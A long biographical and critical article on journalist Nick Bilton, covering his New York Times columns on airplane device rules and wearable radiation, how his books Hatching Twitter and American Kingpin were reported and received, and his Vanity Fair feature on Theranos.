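# Nick Bilton's career at The New York Times, at Vanity Fair and in books and film

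## From designer to technology columnist at The New York Times, 2003 to 2016

Nick Bilton is a British-American technology journalist, author and filmmaker. Since 28 May 2026 he has been executive producer of *60 Minutes*, the weekly news magazine of the American network CBS, where he is in charge of the programme's content and staff. He still held the post in October 2026, when *The Letter 60 Minutes' Controversial New Guy Sent Staff* (Scott, 2026) covered his letter to the staff about the show's direction. Before joining *60 Minutes*, he spent thirteen years at The New York Times and ten at the magazine Vanity Fair, and wrote three books, the best known of which are *Hatching Twitter* (2013) and *American Kingpin* (2017).

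### From the design desk to Bits

Bilton joined the Times in 2003 as a designer. According to the business-journalism site Talking Biz News, his first job was art director of Business Day, the paper's business section. The job involved layout and pictures rather than reporting. He then worked with Tom Bodkin, the paper's head of design, on Times Reader, a program for reading the newspaper on a screen and the paper's first tablet app. He later moved to the company's research and development lab, where his work led to a patent.

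In 2009 he returned to the business section, this time as lead writer of Bits, the Times's technology blog. When the paper later closed Bits as a separate blog, its editors recalled, in a post that Nieman Lab quoted, that blogs had once been their only way to publish without waiting for print deadlines. A fast, informal outlet like that had room for someone who knew the machines well but had never worked a beat. Bilton had spent years on reading software and in the lab, and he belonged to NYC Resistor, a Brooklyn workshop for people who build their own electronics. But none of his earlier jobs had given him practice in weighing sources who disagree or in reading research outside his own field.

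His first book, *I Live in the Future & Here's How It Works*, came out in 2010, about a year into the blogging job. Leading Authorities' *Nick Bilton*, a speakers' bureau profile, presents it as a study of what a "byte-sized culture" does to the brain, based on work in neuroscience and memory laboratories, with forecasts for two to twenty years ahead. People have feared that each new medium would ruin their minds and morals, and Bilton thinks the alarm over the internet is the latest example. He is optimistic, arguing that brains adapt, sometimes in useful ways. His lesson for media companies is that people will pay for a convenient, well-told experience that fits the moment they are in, but not much for content alone.

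By the autumn of 2011, Bilton had reportedly turned down a $1.5 million offer from CBS and its technology site CNET. Roush (2011), in *NYT tech writer Bilton turns down huge offer from CNET/CBS*, relayed this report from the technology blogger Michael Arrington, whose figures came from one unnamed source and deserve some caution. Bilton would have written heavily for CNET and appeared regularly on television, for more than $500,000 a year. The CBS-owned publisher Simon & Schuster would also have bought his next book, "Owned", about the end of privacy and ownership.

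He stayed, and in 2011 he also began Disruptions, the technology column that made him well known. It ran on the Bits blog until 2014, when Bilton moved to the Styles section and took the column with him. Its subjects ranged from the social effects of the web to, in 2014, the risks of artificial intelligence. Two runs of the column had lasting consequences, and they show his method at its best and worst.

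### The ban on devices during take-off and landing

The rule Bilton challenged, which restricted passengers' use of electronic devices on planes, began in 1966. Lowy (2013), in *FAA OKs air passengers using most electronic gadgets on planes*, traced it to reports that passengers' FM radios were interfering with navigation and communications equipment. By 2011, passengers had to switch off every phone, tablet and e-reader when the door closed, keep them off until the plane reached 10,000 feet, and switch them off again for the descent.

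In November 2011, Bilton used his Disruptions column to ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, why passengers could not read a Kindle or an iPad during take-off, even though both have an airplane mode that turns off their radios. Les Dorr, an FAA spokesman, told him there was no evidence that the devices could interfere with a plane and none that they couldn't.

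A month later, Bilton had results from EMT Labs, an independent testing firm in Mountain View, California, which The Times had employed to measure the electromagnetic energy a Kindle gives off. Marketplace's *Nick Bilton still really really wants to read his Kindle* (2011) repeated the figures. A plane must withstand up to 100 volts per metre of interference before the FAA approves it. The Kindle emitted less than 30 microvolts (0.00003 volts) per metre, more than three million times less. Bilton also tested a voice recorder, which passengers could use throughout a flight, and it emitted about as much as the Kindle.

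The column is well written but less conclusive than it looks. The 100-volt figure concerns how much interference a plane can take before its electronics misbehave. A plane also carries radio receivers, which are designed to pick up faint signals, and a far weaker emission on the wrong frequency might disturb them. Testing one Kindle on a bench doesn't show whether that would happen, or what effect a cabin full of different gadgets would have, some with their radios left on.

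His case was stronger against the officials' reasons, which kept changing. In a later column, quoted at length in the blog post *Airplane Mode* (2013), Bilton wrote that Dorr had first cited caution and the need for passengers to pay attention. Another FAA representative then told him that emissions from an iPad or Kindle could be enough to disrupt the flight. A few weeks later, the agency announced that pilots could use iPads in the cockpit in place of paper manuals. Asked about this, the agency said that "two iPads are very different than 200." Bilton's own accounts are not entirely consistent, though. According to Marketplace's summary, he reported in December 2011 that the authorities agreed the ban had nothing to do with distraction, but in the later column he listed attention among Dorr's original reasons.

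The sharpest objection came from Christine Negroni, an aviation reporter who had written for the Times that same year about electromagnetic interference with navigation systems. She complained, in remarks that MPR News' *Reporter* (2011) reprinted, that Bilton had spoken to "about half a dozen people" over four posts and then told readers it was time to change the rules. Pilots had reported odd instrument behaviour that they suspected devices had caused. Negroni argued that such events predict danger better than accidents do, so a regulator should act on them before a crash. An airline captain who commented on one of her later posts thought the pilots' reports were worthless as evidence and said he had never seen a hint of interference. Bilton wanted the FAA to show harm before it inconvenienced millions of people, while Negroni wanted gadget users to show first that their devices were safe.

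The FAA then slowly moved toward Bilton's position. In 2012, after more questions from him, it seemed ready to reconsider the rule. Discover's *The FAA Might Eventually Allow Kindles and iPads During Takeoff* explained that this would not be simple, because the last comprehensive tests dated from 2006, before either device existed, and the guidelines required an airline to test each version of each device separately. On 7 January 2013 the agency's head, Michael Huerta, set up a committee to review the policy. That March Bilton reported, citing people working with an industry group on the question, that the agency hoped to relax the rule for reading devices by the end of the year, but not for cellphones.

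The change that Huerta announced on 31 October 2013 went further. Airlines could let passengers use phones, tablets and e-readers in airplane mode throughout a flight, once each airline had checked its fleet and revised its manuals (Huerta, 2013, *Portable Electronic Devices Presser*). The committee had found that most commercial planes tolerate radio interference from such devices. It made an exception for some low-visibility landings, about one per cent of flights, where the landing systems might not tolerate the interference. Passengers still had to stow laptops and other heavy items, and phone calls were still banned under a separate regulator's rules.

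Many people gave Bilton the credit. Skift (2013), a travel-industry news site, collected tweets celebrating "Nick Bilton Day" and described his "one-man crusade", adding that he had the Times behind him. In a second article, *Here Are the 28 People You Can Thank* (2013), Skift listed the committee members who had signed the 222-page report, but still wrote that Bilton had "singlehandedly changed the course of this discussion." Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, included "a big hat tip to Nick Bilton" in the company's quarterly results (Amazon, 2013).

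"Singlehandedly" is too strong. Bezos thanked Bilton, but Amazon, which makes the Kindle, had its own campaign. In 2011 it loaded an airliner with Kindles, flew it around and found no problems. Bezos told Bilton about the experiment, and GeekWire noted that the company had sent its findings to the FAA. An Amazon executive, Paul Misener, had a leading role on the advisory committee. On or about the day after the rule changed, Amazon discounted its e-readers under the promotional code "ThnksFAA", and a vice-president said, according to Business Insider's *THANKS, FAA*, that the company had been fighting on the issue for years. Senator Claire McCaskill was also pressing the agency. The rule was going to come under review at some point anyway. Lowy cited studies in which as many as a third of passengers forgot or ignored the instruction to switch off their devices, and newer planes had better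 shielding and often carried their own Wi-Fi.

Bilton probably brought the date forward. The questions, the embarrassing answers and the lab test all came before the committee existed, and they drew national attention to an obscure regulation. His columns "helped press" the FAA, according to his biography on Edge, a site for essays on science and ideas, and that description is about right. Huerta thanked the committee and did not name any journalist.

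Negroni was not persuaded. In Negroni (2013), *On Electronic Devices on Planes, Facts A Minor Factor*, she found plenty to worry her in the committee's report, including the finding that even newer aircraft have sensitive receivers that devices might affect. She thought social and commercial pressure had moved faster than the science. The low-visibility exception supports her point about the receivers, but it also shows how small the committee judged the remaining problem to be. Bilton's conclusion held up for someone who only wanted to read a Kindle in clear weather.

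### The wearables column

On 18 March 2015, shortly before the first Apple Watch went on sale, the Times published Bilton's Disruptions column online under the headline "Could Wearable Computers Be as Harmful as Cigarettes?" Bilton began with the long-standing suspicion that radiation from mobile phones causes brain tumours and other illness, and asked whether wearable computers might do the same. He admitted that there was no definitive research on wearables and proposed to "hypothesize a bit" from the research on phones.

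He relied mainly on three sources. The first was a panel of the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, whose 31 scientists from 14 countries had reviewed dozens of studies. The second was research suggesting that long periods on a mobile or cordless phone could triple the risk of a certain brain cancer. The third was Joseph Mercola, an osteopath and online health entrepreneur, who told him that a wearable device without a 3G connection would do minimal harm, if any. Bilton ended by saying that he had stopped holding a phone to his head, and that he would buy the watch but keep it away from his head and limit how long children played with it.

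Scientists and science writers rebutted this within hours. The cancer agency had classed this kind of radiation as a "possible" carcinogen, while tobacco smoke is a known one, and its categories rank the strength of the evidence for a hazard, not how much harm a given dose does. Andrew Maynard, who studies risk, discussed what the classification means in an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, and explained why a device on the wrist differs from a phone against the skull. The astronomer Phil Plait argued in Syfy's *Fear Mongering in the NYT* that if heavy phone use tripled the risk of brain cancer, the disease should have become more common as phones spread, and cancer statistics show that it hasn't. A surgeon who blogs at Respectful Insolence accused Bilton of misreading studies the way cranks do.

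Mercola drew the most scorn. Kloor, in *A Badly Flawed NYT Story Trumpets Cell Phone Health Dangers*, noted that the US Food and Drug Administration had sent Mercola warnings over some of his medical claims, which the column did not mention. Kloor also contrasted the column with the Mayo Clinic's statement that there was no consensus on any cancer risk from phones. The first Apple Watch had no 3G connection, so even Mercola, the column's weakest source, had in effect cleared the product in the comments Bilton quoted.

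Margaret Sullivan, the Times's public editor, who judged the paper's journalism on behalf of readers, responded the next day. Talking Biz News quoted her as writing that Bilton's often engaging writing on technology "doesn't make him a health or science expert", and that a non-expert writing on a complicated subject needs extra checking, which "didn't happen here." She did not object to the topic or its place in Styles, but she thought that even a columnist had to interpret facts with care and that the paper's own staff could have done some of the vetting. The Science desk objected to the headline and got it toned down.

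By 20 March the editors had added a note at the foot of the column. They conceded that it had given an inadequate account of the research, that studies had found no reliable evidence of a cancer risk from phones, and that Bilton should either have told readers about the criticism of Mercola or not have quoted him. They also disowned the comparison with cigarettes. John Gruber wrote in *Nick Bilton Shits the Bed* (2015), on his technology blog Daring Fireball, that the addendum "pretty much walks back the whole piece" and belonged at the top. Defector's *Bari Weiss Hires Credulous Dope To Run 60 Minutes* (2026), a hostile article that held the episode against Bilton, counted 203 words in the note and 98 in a separate correction.

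Bilton was not solely to blame. Sullivan returned to the case in April and found that the copy desk had written a mild headline, "New Wearable Gadgets, New Health Concerns", which a web producer replaced with the one about cigarettes, apparently to attract attention. *Ignorance Drowns Out Precaution*, published by Microwave News, a newsletter that has long argued that such radiation is dangerous, defended Bilton. It argued that he had given sensible advice under uncertainty, that he had also cited Lennart Hardell, a Swedish researcher with many peer-reviewed papers on the subject, and that the critics had focused on Mercola and ignored the literature. The newsletter later added that Carlos Slim, a telecoms magnate, had become the largest shareholder in the Times outside the controlling family, but it gave no evidence that this had influenced anyone. The defence works for the advice to use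 a headset, which costs nothing. It is less convincing for the column as a whole, because advice to be careful is useful only to readers who know how weak the evidence is, and Bilton had made it look stronger than it was.

Bilton stood by the column. He told Sullivan that he had begun the research thinking the cancer studies were "bogus" but had changed his mind, and that he would probably keep his soon-to-be-born son away from mobile phones, since "erring on the side of caution" seemed the intelligent course until there was more research. The FAA's spokesman had made nearly the same argument to him about Kindles in 2011, and Bilton had found it absurd. The two positions are compatible, since choosing to give up a device is different from forbidding it to everyone on a plane. But in his Kindle reporting he had pressed the agency for its evidence and had a laboratory take measurements. For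 the cancer column he read the papers himself, and nobody with the training to check his reading saw the column before it was published.

Bilton stayed at the Times for about another year. On 1 March 2016, Roush (2016) reported in *Bilton leaving NY Times for Vanity Fair* that he was leaving to cover technology and business as a special correspondent for the magazine, where he had already freelanced.

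## How Hatching Twitter and American Kingpin were reported and received

Bilton's two best-known books are reconstructed narratives, non-fiction told in scenes that he did not witness but rebuilt from interviews and records. He did far more research for them than for any column, but they are harder to check. Readers of the wearables column could look up the cancer studies to see whether Bilton had understood them, but readers who wonder how he knows what a tipsy entrepreneur was thinking in a parked car in 2006 have to rely on what he discloses about his method. He discloses a fair amount for *Hatching Twitter*, and most of the arguments about the book concern what he leaves out.

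### Rebuilding Twitter's first years

In an NPR interview transcribed in Alabama Public Radio's *Hatching Twitter* (2013), Bilton recalled selling his Twitter book to his publisher on the premise that Jack Dorsey was the company's sole founder and the next Steve Jobs, and that the others had unjustly thrown Dorsey out. Early documents and internal emails convinced him that this was wrong. The founders would not talk to him at first, but eventually all of them did, at length.

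Bilton lists his sources in the author's note to *Hatching Twitter* (2013). Twitter refused him official access, but its current and former board members and all four co-founders gave him more than 65 hours of interviews between them. He spent several hundred hours in all interviewing employees, government officials, competitors, and the friends and partners of executives, and he recorded most of the conversations. He also obtained or read more than a thousand documents, including staff emails, board presentations, contracts, calendars and confidential legal notices.

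Bilton and a researcher also went through tens of thousands of old tweets, photos and videos. In an interview with Randol (2013), *Chaos Theory*, he gave an example of their value. Twitter had launched at the Love Parade, a San Francisco rave, and everyone he spoke to placed this in June or July. Bilton found that the parade took place in September, then found tweets that Dorsey and others had sent from it. He used Flickr photos to see what people wore on a given day and almanacs to check the weather. He also did "a lot of research into how to write murder mysteries", which helps to explain the book's cliffhangers.

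Bilton turned all this into scenes by following rules he sets out in the same author's note. When people disagreed about when or where something happened, he looked for a document or a post to settle it. If he found none, he estimated the timing, and if the accounts were too far apart, he dropped the episode. He often visited the places he describes in detail. He writes that every thought or feeling he gives a character comes from an interview with that person. Two other rules make the scenes harder to check. He held all the interviews on "background", meaning he could use what people told him but not say who had told him what. He also sometimes mentions events a few months before they happened, to help the reader see why a moment mattered.

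In Bilton's account, Twitter had four founders. Noah Glass had co-founded Odeo, a podcasting start-up, with money from his neighbour Evan Williams, who had sold the blogging service Blogger to Google. Apple then announced that it would add podcasts to iTunes, which left Odeo with little reason to exist. In *All Is Fair in Love and Twitter* (2013), his adaptation of the book for The New York Times' magazine, Bilton writes that Dorsey was a junior engineer at Odeo with an idea for a site where people could post their current status. Glass saw it as a way to connect people, added time stamps, and found the name in a dictionary after his phone vibrated. Williams paid for the project and wanted posts to appear in a stream, as on a blog. Biz Stone, who had worked with Williams on Blogger, helped with the design, while Dorsey and another programmer, Florian Weber, wrote the code.

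The founders then pushed one another out. Williams forced Glass to leave in the summer of 2006, and Dorsey soon became chief executive. Under Dorsey the site kept crashing, the bill for text messages approached six figures a month, and he habitually left at about six for yoga, drawing or fashion classes. The board replaced him with Williams in 2008. Dorsey went on to tell interviewers that he had invented Twitter, and *60 Minutes*, the programme Bilton now runs, reported that he did so out of a fascination with trains, maps and how cities work. In October 2010 the board removed Williams as well. Stone, the diplomat of the group, later left "without much of a choice", as Bilton put it in Digiday's *NYT's Nick Bilton*.

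### One scene, from source to page

Much of this account rests on a single conversation. At around two in the morning in late February 2006, Dorsey and Glass sat in Glass's parked car in the rain, sobering up after a night of drinking vodka and Red Bull. Dorsey said he was going to quit technology and become a fashion designer. Glass asked what else interested him, and Dorsey brought up his status site. Glass had heard the idea before and been unimpressed. This time, with his marriage failing, he thought such a site could make him feel less alone.

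The magazine version shows that Bilton's source for the conversation in the car was Glass, who "recalls" Dorsey's line about fashion and "would later recall" staring out of the window. Glass was remembering a boozy conversation about seven years later, and only memory supports the exact words. Some of the account has outside support. Dorsey did later take a course at a fashion school. Glass wrote the first blog post about Twitter, and according to Bilton's interview with Randol, the post already described how the service could make people feel less alone, so that feeling was not a later embellishment. Other people attended the meeting at Odeo the next morning, and Bilton quotes an email from a few weeks afterwards in which Williams chooses Twitter over the company's other projects.

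Bilton could not keep the "Glass recalls" tags in the book because of the background rule. He also expands Glass's thought. In a passage quoted in The Millions' *A Startup Soap Opera* (2013), he writes that the technology could erase a loneliness that all four founders had grown up with and that "an entire generation" felt at its computer screens. Nothing in the text separates Glass's loneliness that night, which Bilton reported, from the generation's loneliness, which is his interpretation.

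Readers can check only part of the opening scene of *Hatching Twitter*. At 10:43 a.m. on 4 October 2010, Williams is about to be sick into a wastebasket before he tells the staff that he is stepping down. Readers can confirm the 165 million registered users in the company's public blog post from that day, which also includes the sentence in which Williams claims to have chosen his successor, Dick Costolo. They have to trust Bilton and his sources about the wastebasket.

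The scene contains an anachronism. Bilton places copies of The New Yorker, The Economist and The New York Times in the lobby, each with articles about Twitter's part in the revolutions "now taking place in the Middle East", which he says would bring down rulers in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen. The Tunisian protests began in December 2010, more than two months after the scene. Bilton admits in the author's note that he mentions some things early, and this is presumably one of them. It does not harm the story of the boardroom coup, but he presents the publications in the same way as the wastebasket, so readers cannot tell which of the two he moved in time.

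### The portrait of Dorsey

According to Fortune's *6 things we learned from 'Hatching Twitter'* (2013), Dorsey was rumoured before publication to be Bilton's main source, and many people expected the book to be sympathetic to him, but he turned out to be its villain.

The most serious factual dispute is over who got rid of Glass. Bilton writes that Dorsey threatened to quit unless Williams let Glass go, then acted astonished when Glass told him the news over drinks. Dorsey gave a different account to D. T. Max of The New Yorker, whose profile came out within days of the magazine extract. The Next Web's *Jack Dorsey denies ousting forgotten founder* (2013) quotes the profile. "I didn't give an ultimatum," Dorsey said, adding that he lacked the leverage for one. He said Williams asked him whether they should let Glass go, and he answered that he didn't think he could work with Glass "in his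 current state". Max also cited early employees who disputed that Glass had been central to inventing Twitter, though he noted that Dorsey's account of his time in charge "edits out his own failings."

The two versions are closer than they sound. An important engineer who tells his boss he can't work with someone comes close to giving an ultimatum, whether or not he means to. But Bilton had said he would leave out episodes on which the accounts differed too much, and he kept this one and told it one way. Dorsey may have told him something else, or Bilton may have found another source more believable. Since Bilton names no sources, readers can't find out. Tweets can show where Dorsey was on a given evening and what he was wearing, but not what he said to Williams in private, and the disputes over the book are about private conversations and motives.

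Several reviewers thought Bilton had taken sides. The Omnivore's *Hatching Twitter by Nick Bilton* (2013) quotes The Economist's critic, who called the treatment of Dorsey a "hatchet job" and the only thing that marred the book. Hannah Kuchler of the Financial Times found Bilton at his best when he used tweets, photos and videos to cut through the founders' competing myths, and at his worst when he used clichés to show that he preferred Williams. Maud Newton's review in The New York Times was warmer, calling the book "fast-paced and perceptive". She noted that Dorsey is sympathetic at first but becomes the most "chillingly ambitious" of the four founders. Her review deserves a little less weight because Bilton was a Times columnist.

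Bilton's defence was that the reporting had led him there. In WAER's *Nick Bilton On Twitter's Creation Myth & 'Forgotten Founder'* (2013) he said he had believed the legend of Dorsey as lone inventor, and that people he had taken for the good guys turned out to be some of the bad guys. It counts in his favour that he abandoned the view in his own book proposal. Still, the book kept the proposal's plot and reversed the roles, so that a scheming Dorsey wrongs Williams instead of a power-hungry Williams wronging Dorsey. When Randol remarked that Dorsey came off badly, Bilton laughed and agreed, then brought up Weber, who had sat beside Dorsey writing the first version of the site and "didn't get a penny" while Dorsey stood to make a fortune. Bilton could not understand why Dorsey would not share some of it. That is a reasonable moral judgement, but it has no bearing on whether Dorsey gave an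 ultimatum in 2006.

### Other objections to Hatching Twitter

Critics also disagreed about how the book presented its subjects' thoughts. GeekWire's reviewer, who admired the book, sometimes wondered how Bilton's account "didn't just come out of his head", and credited the depth of the reporting. Kirkus's reviewer found that the narrative went so far into its subjects' thoughts that it could seem to blur reporting and fiction, but passed on Bilton's assurance that he had assumed none of them. The critic in The Millions was less willing to trust that assurance, because the passages about motive had notably few quotations in a book otherwise full of them. The same review mentions public comments on the accuracy of the magazine extract by Tony Stubblebine, Dorsey's boss at Odeo. The critic thought Stubblebine was making the same point Mark Zuckerberg once made about the film *The Social Network*,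 that people who write about Silicon Valley can't accept that someone might build a thing because he likes building things.

The objection has some force. Bilton's rule ensures that somebody told him about each feeling, but people interviewed years later, after a falling-out and with a stock market flotation coming, may not remember their feelings accurately or report them honestly. He had the same worry about dates and used tweets to correct them, but he had no similar check on feelings.

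Critics faulted the prose more than the research. Arifa Akbar of The Independent, also in The Omnivore's collection, thought the mannered writing and constant attention to clothes made parts of the book read "like a bad novel". The Star Tribune's *Hatching Twitter* criticized the book's "weak anecdotes and schlocky metaphors" but thought the excruciating account of Dorsey carried it. This review shares its wording with the Los Angeles Times' *'Hatching Twitter' is a Silicon Valley drama of feuding founders* (2013), so the two should count as one opinion. Besides the founders' feuds, the longer version discussed what it means for a few private companies to hold so much of what the public says, which the critic called "a free-speech land grab".

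Oliver Burkeman, reviewing *Hatching Twitter* in The Guardian, thought Bilton told the story "with verve", but was struck by how irrelevant the founders' bickering seemed to Twitter as a cultural phenomenon. While Dorsey and Williams fought, users were inventing the retweet, the @ reply and the hashtag. A harsher critic at the Institute of Network Cultures (2014), a Dutch research centre, found both the book and its characters "void of any idea".

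The second complaint goes too far. Bilton gives real attention to an argument over what the box on Twitter's home page should ask. Dorsey wanted "What are you doing?", which makes the site a place to talk about oneself, and Williams wanted "What's happening?", which makes it a place for news. Bilton argues that Twitter needed both. Mat Honan of Wired praised him for showing how the personalities influenced the product. Burkeman's point is harder to answer. Bilton's best reply, in the interview with Randol, is that the chaos was useful because it kept the founders too busy to interfere with what users were making. That concedes most of what Burkeman said about the users but still gives the feud a part in what happened, and there is no way to test who is right.

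### The chat logs behind American Kingpin

Bilton's next book, *American Kingpin* (2017), is about Ross Ulbricht, a young Texan who in 2011 opened Silk Road, an online market where people bought drugs with bitcoin. Ulbricht ran it under the name Dread Pirate Roberts. Bilton said on the podcast The Art of Charm that for most of three years, Ulbricht's computer saved every communication he had with his employees in chat logs and emails. Bilton got access to these, added photos, videos and social media profiles, and built a database of "literally millions of words". Penguin, on its page for the book, gives the figure as "two billion digital words and images". Bilton's figure is more likely, since two billion items in three years would be about 1.8 million a day.

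Bilton had better raw material for American Kingpin than for Hatching Twitter. A chat log keeps the exact words and usually the time, so an account of a conversation between Dread Pirate Roberts and a lieutenant doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory. Readers can also check some of the material, because prosecutors put many of the chats, along with a diary from Ulbricht's laptop, into evidence at his 2015 trial in New York. The logs can't prove who was typing, however. Ulbricht's lawyers admitted that he had created Silk Road but argued that he soon handed it over and that others had used the name Dread Pirate Roberts. The jury rejected this and convicted him on every count. Bilton's book portrays one man changing over three years, which makes sense only if the jury was right.

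To report the hunt for Ulbricht, Bilton needed a different kind of source, the investigators. Ulbricht had hidden the site with Tor, software that conceals where a server is, and agents from several agencies each had part of the information needed to find him. Christopher Tarbell's team at the FBI obtained a copy of the server, which led them to an internet café in San Francisco. Jared Der-Yeghiayan of Homeland Security had taken over the account of a Silk Road moderator called Cirrus and was working undercover for Dread Pirate Roberts. Gary Alford, a tax investigator, had searched the web for the earliest mentions of the site and found Ulbricht's name.

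SuperSummary's study guide to *American Kingpin* describes how investigators connected Ulbricht to Silk Road. Alford found a Homeland Security report about fake identity cards that Ulbricht had ordered, and saw that Ulbricht had once lived near the café. He then mentioned on a conference call an old question on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, that was linked to the address frosty@frosty.com. Tarbell knew that the Silk Road server was also named "Frosty".

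The guide wrongly attributes that question to a user called "Altoid". According to the court record, Ulbricht posted it on Stack Overflow under his own name and changed the name to "frosty" less than a minute later. The FBI's criminal complaint says that someone used the name "altoid" to promote Silk Road on other forums in January 2011, and that the same user gave out Ulbricht's Gmail address in a job advertisement later that year.

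On 1 October 2013 agents followed Ulbricht to the Glen Park public library in San Francisco. Der-Yeghiayan, posing as Cirrus, got him to log in to the site's control panel. Two agents behind Ulbricht staged a loud quarrel, and when he turned to look, another took his open laptop. Had he closed it, encryption would have locked the diary and the logs, and Bilton would have had much less material for his book.

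Two of the government's investigators also committed crimes. A Secret Service agent stole a large sum in bitcoin from the site, and Carl Force, a Drug Enforcement Administration agent, tried to extort money from Ulbricht and sold him information about the investigation. A writer who relies on investigators for scenes has to take such dishonesty into account. The case against Ulbricht rested mainly on his laptop, which neither agent had seized.

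### How Bilton treats Ulbricht

Bilton told the libertarian magazine Reason that at the start he most wanted to understand how Ulbricht felt and why he had done it, whether for money, libertarian principle or something else. Some readers noticed the sympathy. A reader's review on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site, described Bilton's Ulbricht as oddly idealistic and contrasted this with Judge Katherine Forrest's statement that "You are no better a person than any other drug dealer". The reviewer still found the book fascinating. Stewart Baker, a lawyer who interviewed Bilton for Steptoe's *Episode 219 Interview with Nick Bilton*, said all his work had "real narrative drive".

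The murder-for-hire allegations are the hardest part to treat fairly. Penguin presents it as fact that Ulbricht ordered "a hit on a former employee", while Reason says the accusations came up at the trial but he was never charged with them. Neither account is quite complete, because although the New York jury did not have to decide on any murder plot, a separate indictment in Maryland included one, and prosecutors dropped it in 2018. The chats in which Dread Pirate Roberts agrees to pay for killings are in the trial record, and Forrest took them into account when she sentenced Ulbricht to life without parole. There is no evidence that anyone died. In the case of the former employee, the supposed hitman was Force, who faked the death. A writer working from the logs can fairly show a man typing that he wants someone killed, but calling him guilty of it goes beyond what any jury found.

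President Donald Trump gave Ulbricht a full and unconditional pardon on 21 January 2025, as he had promised libertarian voters during his campaign, and Ulbricht was released after more than eleven years in custody. The logs and diary that Bilton used for American Kingpin are still in the record.

Both books were New York Times bestsellers, according to Bilton's biography at Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado. Lionsgate acquired the television rights to *Hatching Twitter* in 2013 and hired Bilton to write the script, but the series was never made. The 2021 film *Silk Road* tells Ulbricht's story but is based on a Rolling Stone article, not on *American Kingpin*.

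## Vanity Fair, the Inside the Hive podcast and writing on artificial intelligence

In April 2016, soon after leaving The New York Times for Vanity Fair, Bilton told Politico, "I think tech coverage in Silicon Valley is completely broken," in an interview partly reprinted by Talking Biz News. He blamed access, saying that a chief executive would give a 45-second interview and get a magazine cover in return. He said much of the other coverage was trivia about hirings and apps that only insiders cared about, and he thought the press should "tell it how it is".

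As a special correspondent, he wrote long features for the magazine and columns for its website. On 1 June 2016 Vanity Fair launched the Hive, a website section for business, politics and technology. According to Digiday's *Vanity Fair ramps up business coverage with The Hive*, Vanity Fair planned to publish more than ten stories a day there, with Bilton among the prominent writers. So he kept writing quick commentary, as he had at the Times, but could now also spend a summer on one company.

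Vanity Fair was an odd place from which to criticize access journalism, because it published an annual ranking of powerful people, the New Establishment List, and ran a summit of the same name. Bilton co-wrote the list from 2015 to 2019. Mark Zuckerberg was the summit's main attraction in 2015, and Elizabeth Holmes, the subject of Bilton's best-known feature, also spoke there that year.

### The Theranos feature

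Holmes dropped out of Stanford at 19 to found Theranos, a blood-testing company. She said it could run hundreds of tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip, and by 2015 it was valued at about $9 billion. That October John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal reported that the technology was faulty and that Theranos ran almost all its tests on other companies' machines. Bilton's feature appeared nearly a year later, in Vanity Fair's October 2016 issue. By then regulators had banned Holmes from running a laboratory for two years, and she was appealing the ban.

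Bilton (2016) could therefore set out to explain why people had believed in the tests, without having to show that they were unreliable. He did this by portraying the people involved. He later told Longform, a podcast on non-fiction writing, that he had always tried to cover "the people of the tech culture, not the tech itself". The feature opens after the Journal's story. Holmes has been shut in a conference room for two days with lawyers and crisis consultants, among half-empty food containers and cups of green juice. Someone suggests asking scientists to defend the company, but none can, because Theranos has not let outsiders publish on its technology. Holmes flies to Boston for a Harvard lunch, gives CNBC an interview, and returns to address her staff, who end up chanting obscenities about Carreyrou.

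Holmes and her former deputy, Ramesh Balwani, declined to talk to Bilton, so this scene depends on unnamed insiders. Elsewhere he names his sources, which his rule for *Hatching Twitter* had prevented. Phyllis Gardner, a professor of medicine at Stanford, told him she had warned Holmes at the start that the idea would not work. Pricking a finger breaks up cells, and the debris makes the sample too unreliable for most of the tests Theranos later sold.

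The most serious new material came from Rochelle Gibbons, the widow of Theranos's chief scientist, Ian Gibbons. He had found that the results were off, and in 2013 lawyers in a patent dispute wanted his testimony. She said he believed he would lose his job if he told the truth. One afternoon in May, an assistant called to summon him to a meeting with Holmes the next day. He tried to kill himself that evening and died a week later. His widow said the company responded by calling to demand the return of its confidential property. But Channing Robertson, the Stanford professor who had brought Gibbons to Theranos, recalled him saying several times that the work was good enough to sell. Bilton prints both versions, which makes the feature fairer. He had not done that in *Hatching Twitter* with the disputed ultimatum over Noah Glass.

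Readers at the time were divided about how much the article added. KQED's *5 Things We Didn't Know From Vanity Fair's Theranos Takedown* began its list with the doubts of Holmes's professors. In *The Theranos Story, ch. 19*, Telecare Aware, a trade blog that had followed the company closely, found little new in the article but thought it added "context and color". Both reactions are reasonable, since the trade blog's readers already knew the regulatory history and most of Vanity Fair's probably did not.

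The opening also misdates its scene to "Friday, October 18", but 18 October 2015 was a Sunday. Bilton puts the Journal's article two days earlier, on the 16th, which was a Friday, and near the end he says the advisers gathered on Friday morning. The error doesn't help Theranos's case, but the date is one of the few details of the scene that an outsider can check, and Bilton had taken some trouble to establish the month in which a rave took place for *Hatching Twitter*.

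Bilton's explanation of the scandal is weaker than his reporting, which shows that many of the people Holmes fooled were far from Silicon Valley. He describes the Valley as a confidence game in which founders, investors and the technology press pretend to vet one another and nobody has an interest in objecting. In an earlier piece, quoted in NextDraft's *Theranos Dive*, he had placed the technology press "at the center" of the affair. Yet the feature reports that most of the Valley's investors stayed away. Google Ventures sent someone to take the finger-prick test at a Walgreens pharmacy, and declined to invest after the staff drew several large vials of blood from his arm instead. Much of the money came from mutual funds, private equity and smaller firms on the East Coast. The covers and profiles Bilton lists appeared in Fortune, Forbes, Inc. and The New Yorker, not in Silicon Valley technology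 blogs. He discloses, in brackets, that Holmes had spoken at Vanity Fair's summit less than two weeks before Carreyrou's first story.

### The dispute over credit

When CBS put Bilton in charge of *60 Minutes*, Bill Grueskin, a journalism professor at Columbia and a former editor at the Journal, posted that he remembered Bilton for "stolen-valor coverage of Theranos" published months after Carreyrou broke the story. Bode (2026), in *CBS Fires Scott Pelley For Telling Bari Weiss The Truth*, quoted the post and wrote that Bilton had tried to take credit for the Journal's work.

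The feature doesn't support that, because it treats Carreyrou as its hero and makes clear that he exposed Theranos. Bilton describes how Carreyrou became suspicious after reading Holmes's vague account of her technology in The New Yorker, how he and his editors faced the company's lawyers, and how he followed the first story with more than two dozen others. Bilton also interviewed and quoted Carreyrou, and attributed individual findings to the Journal.

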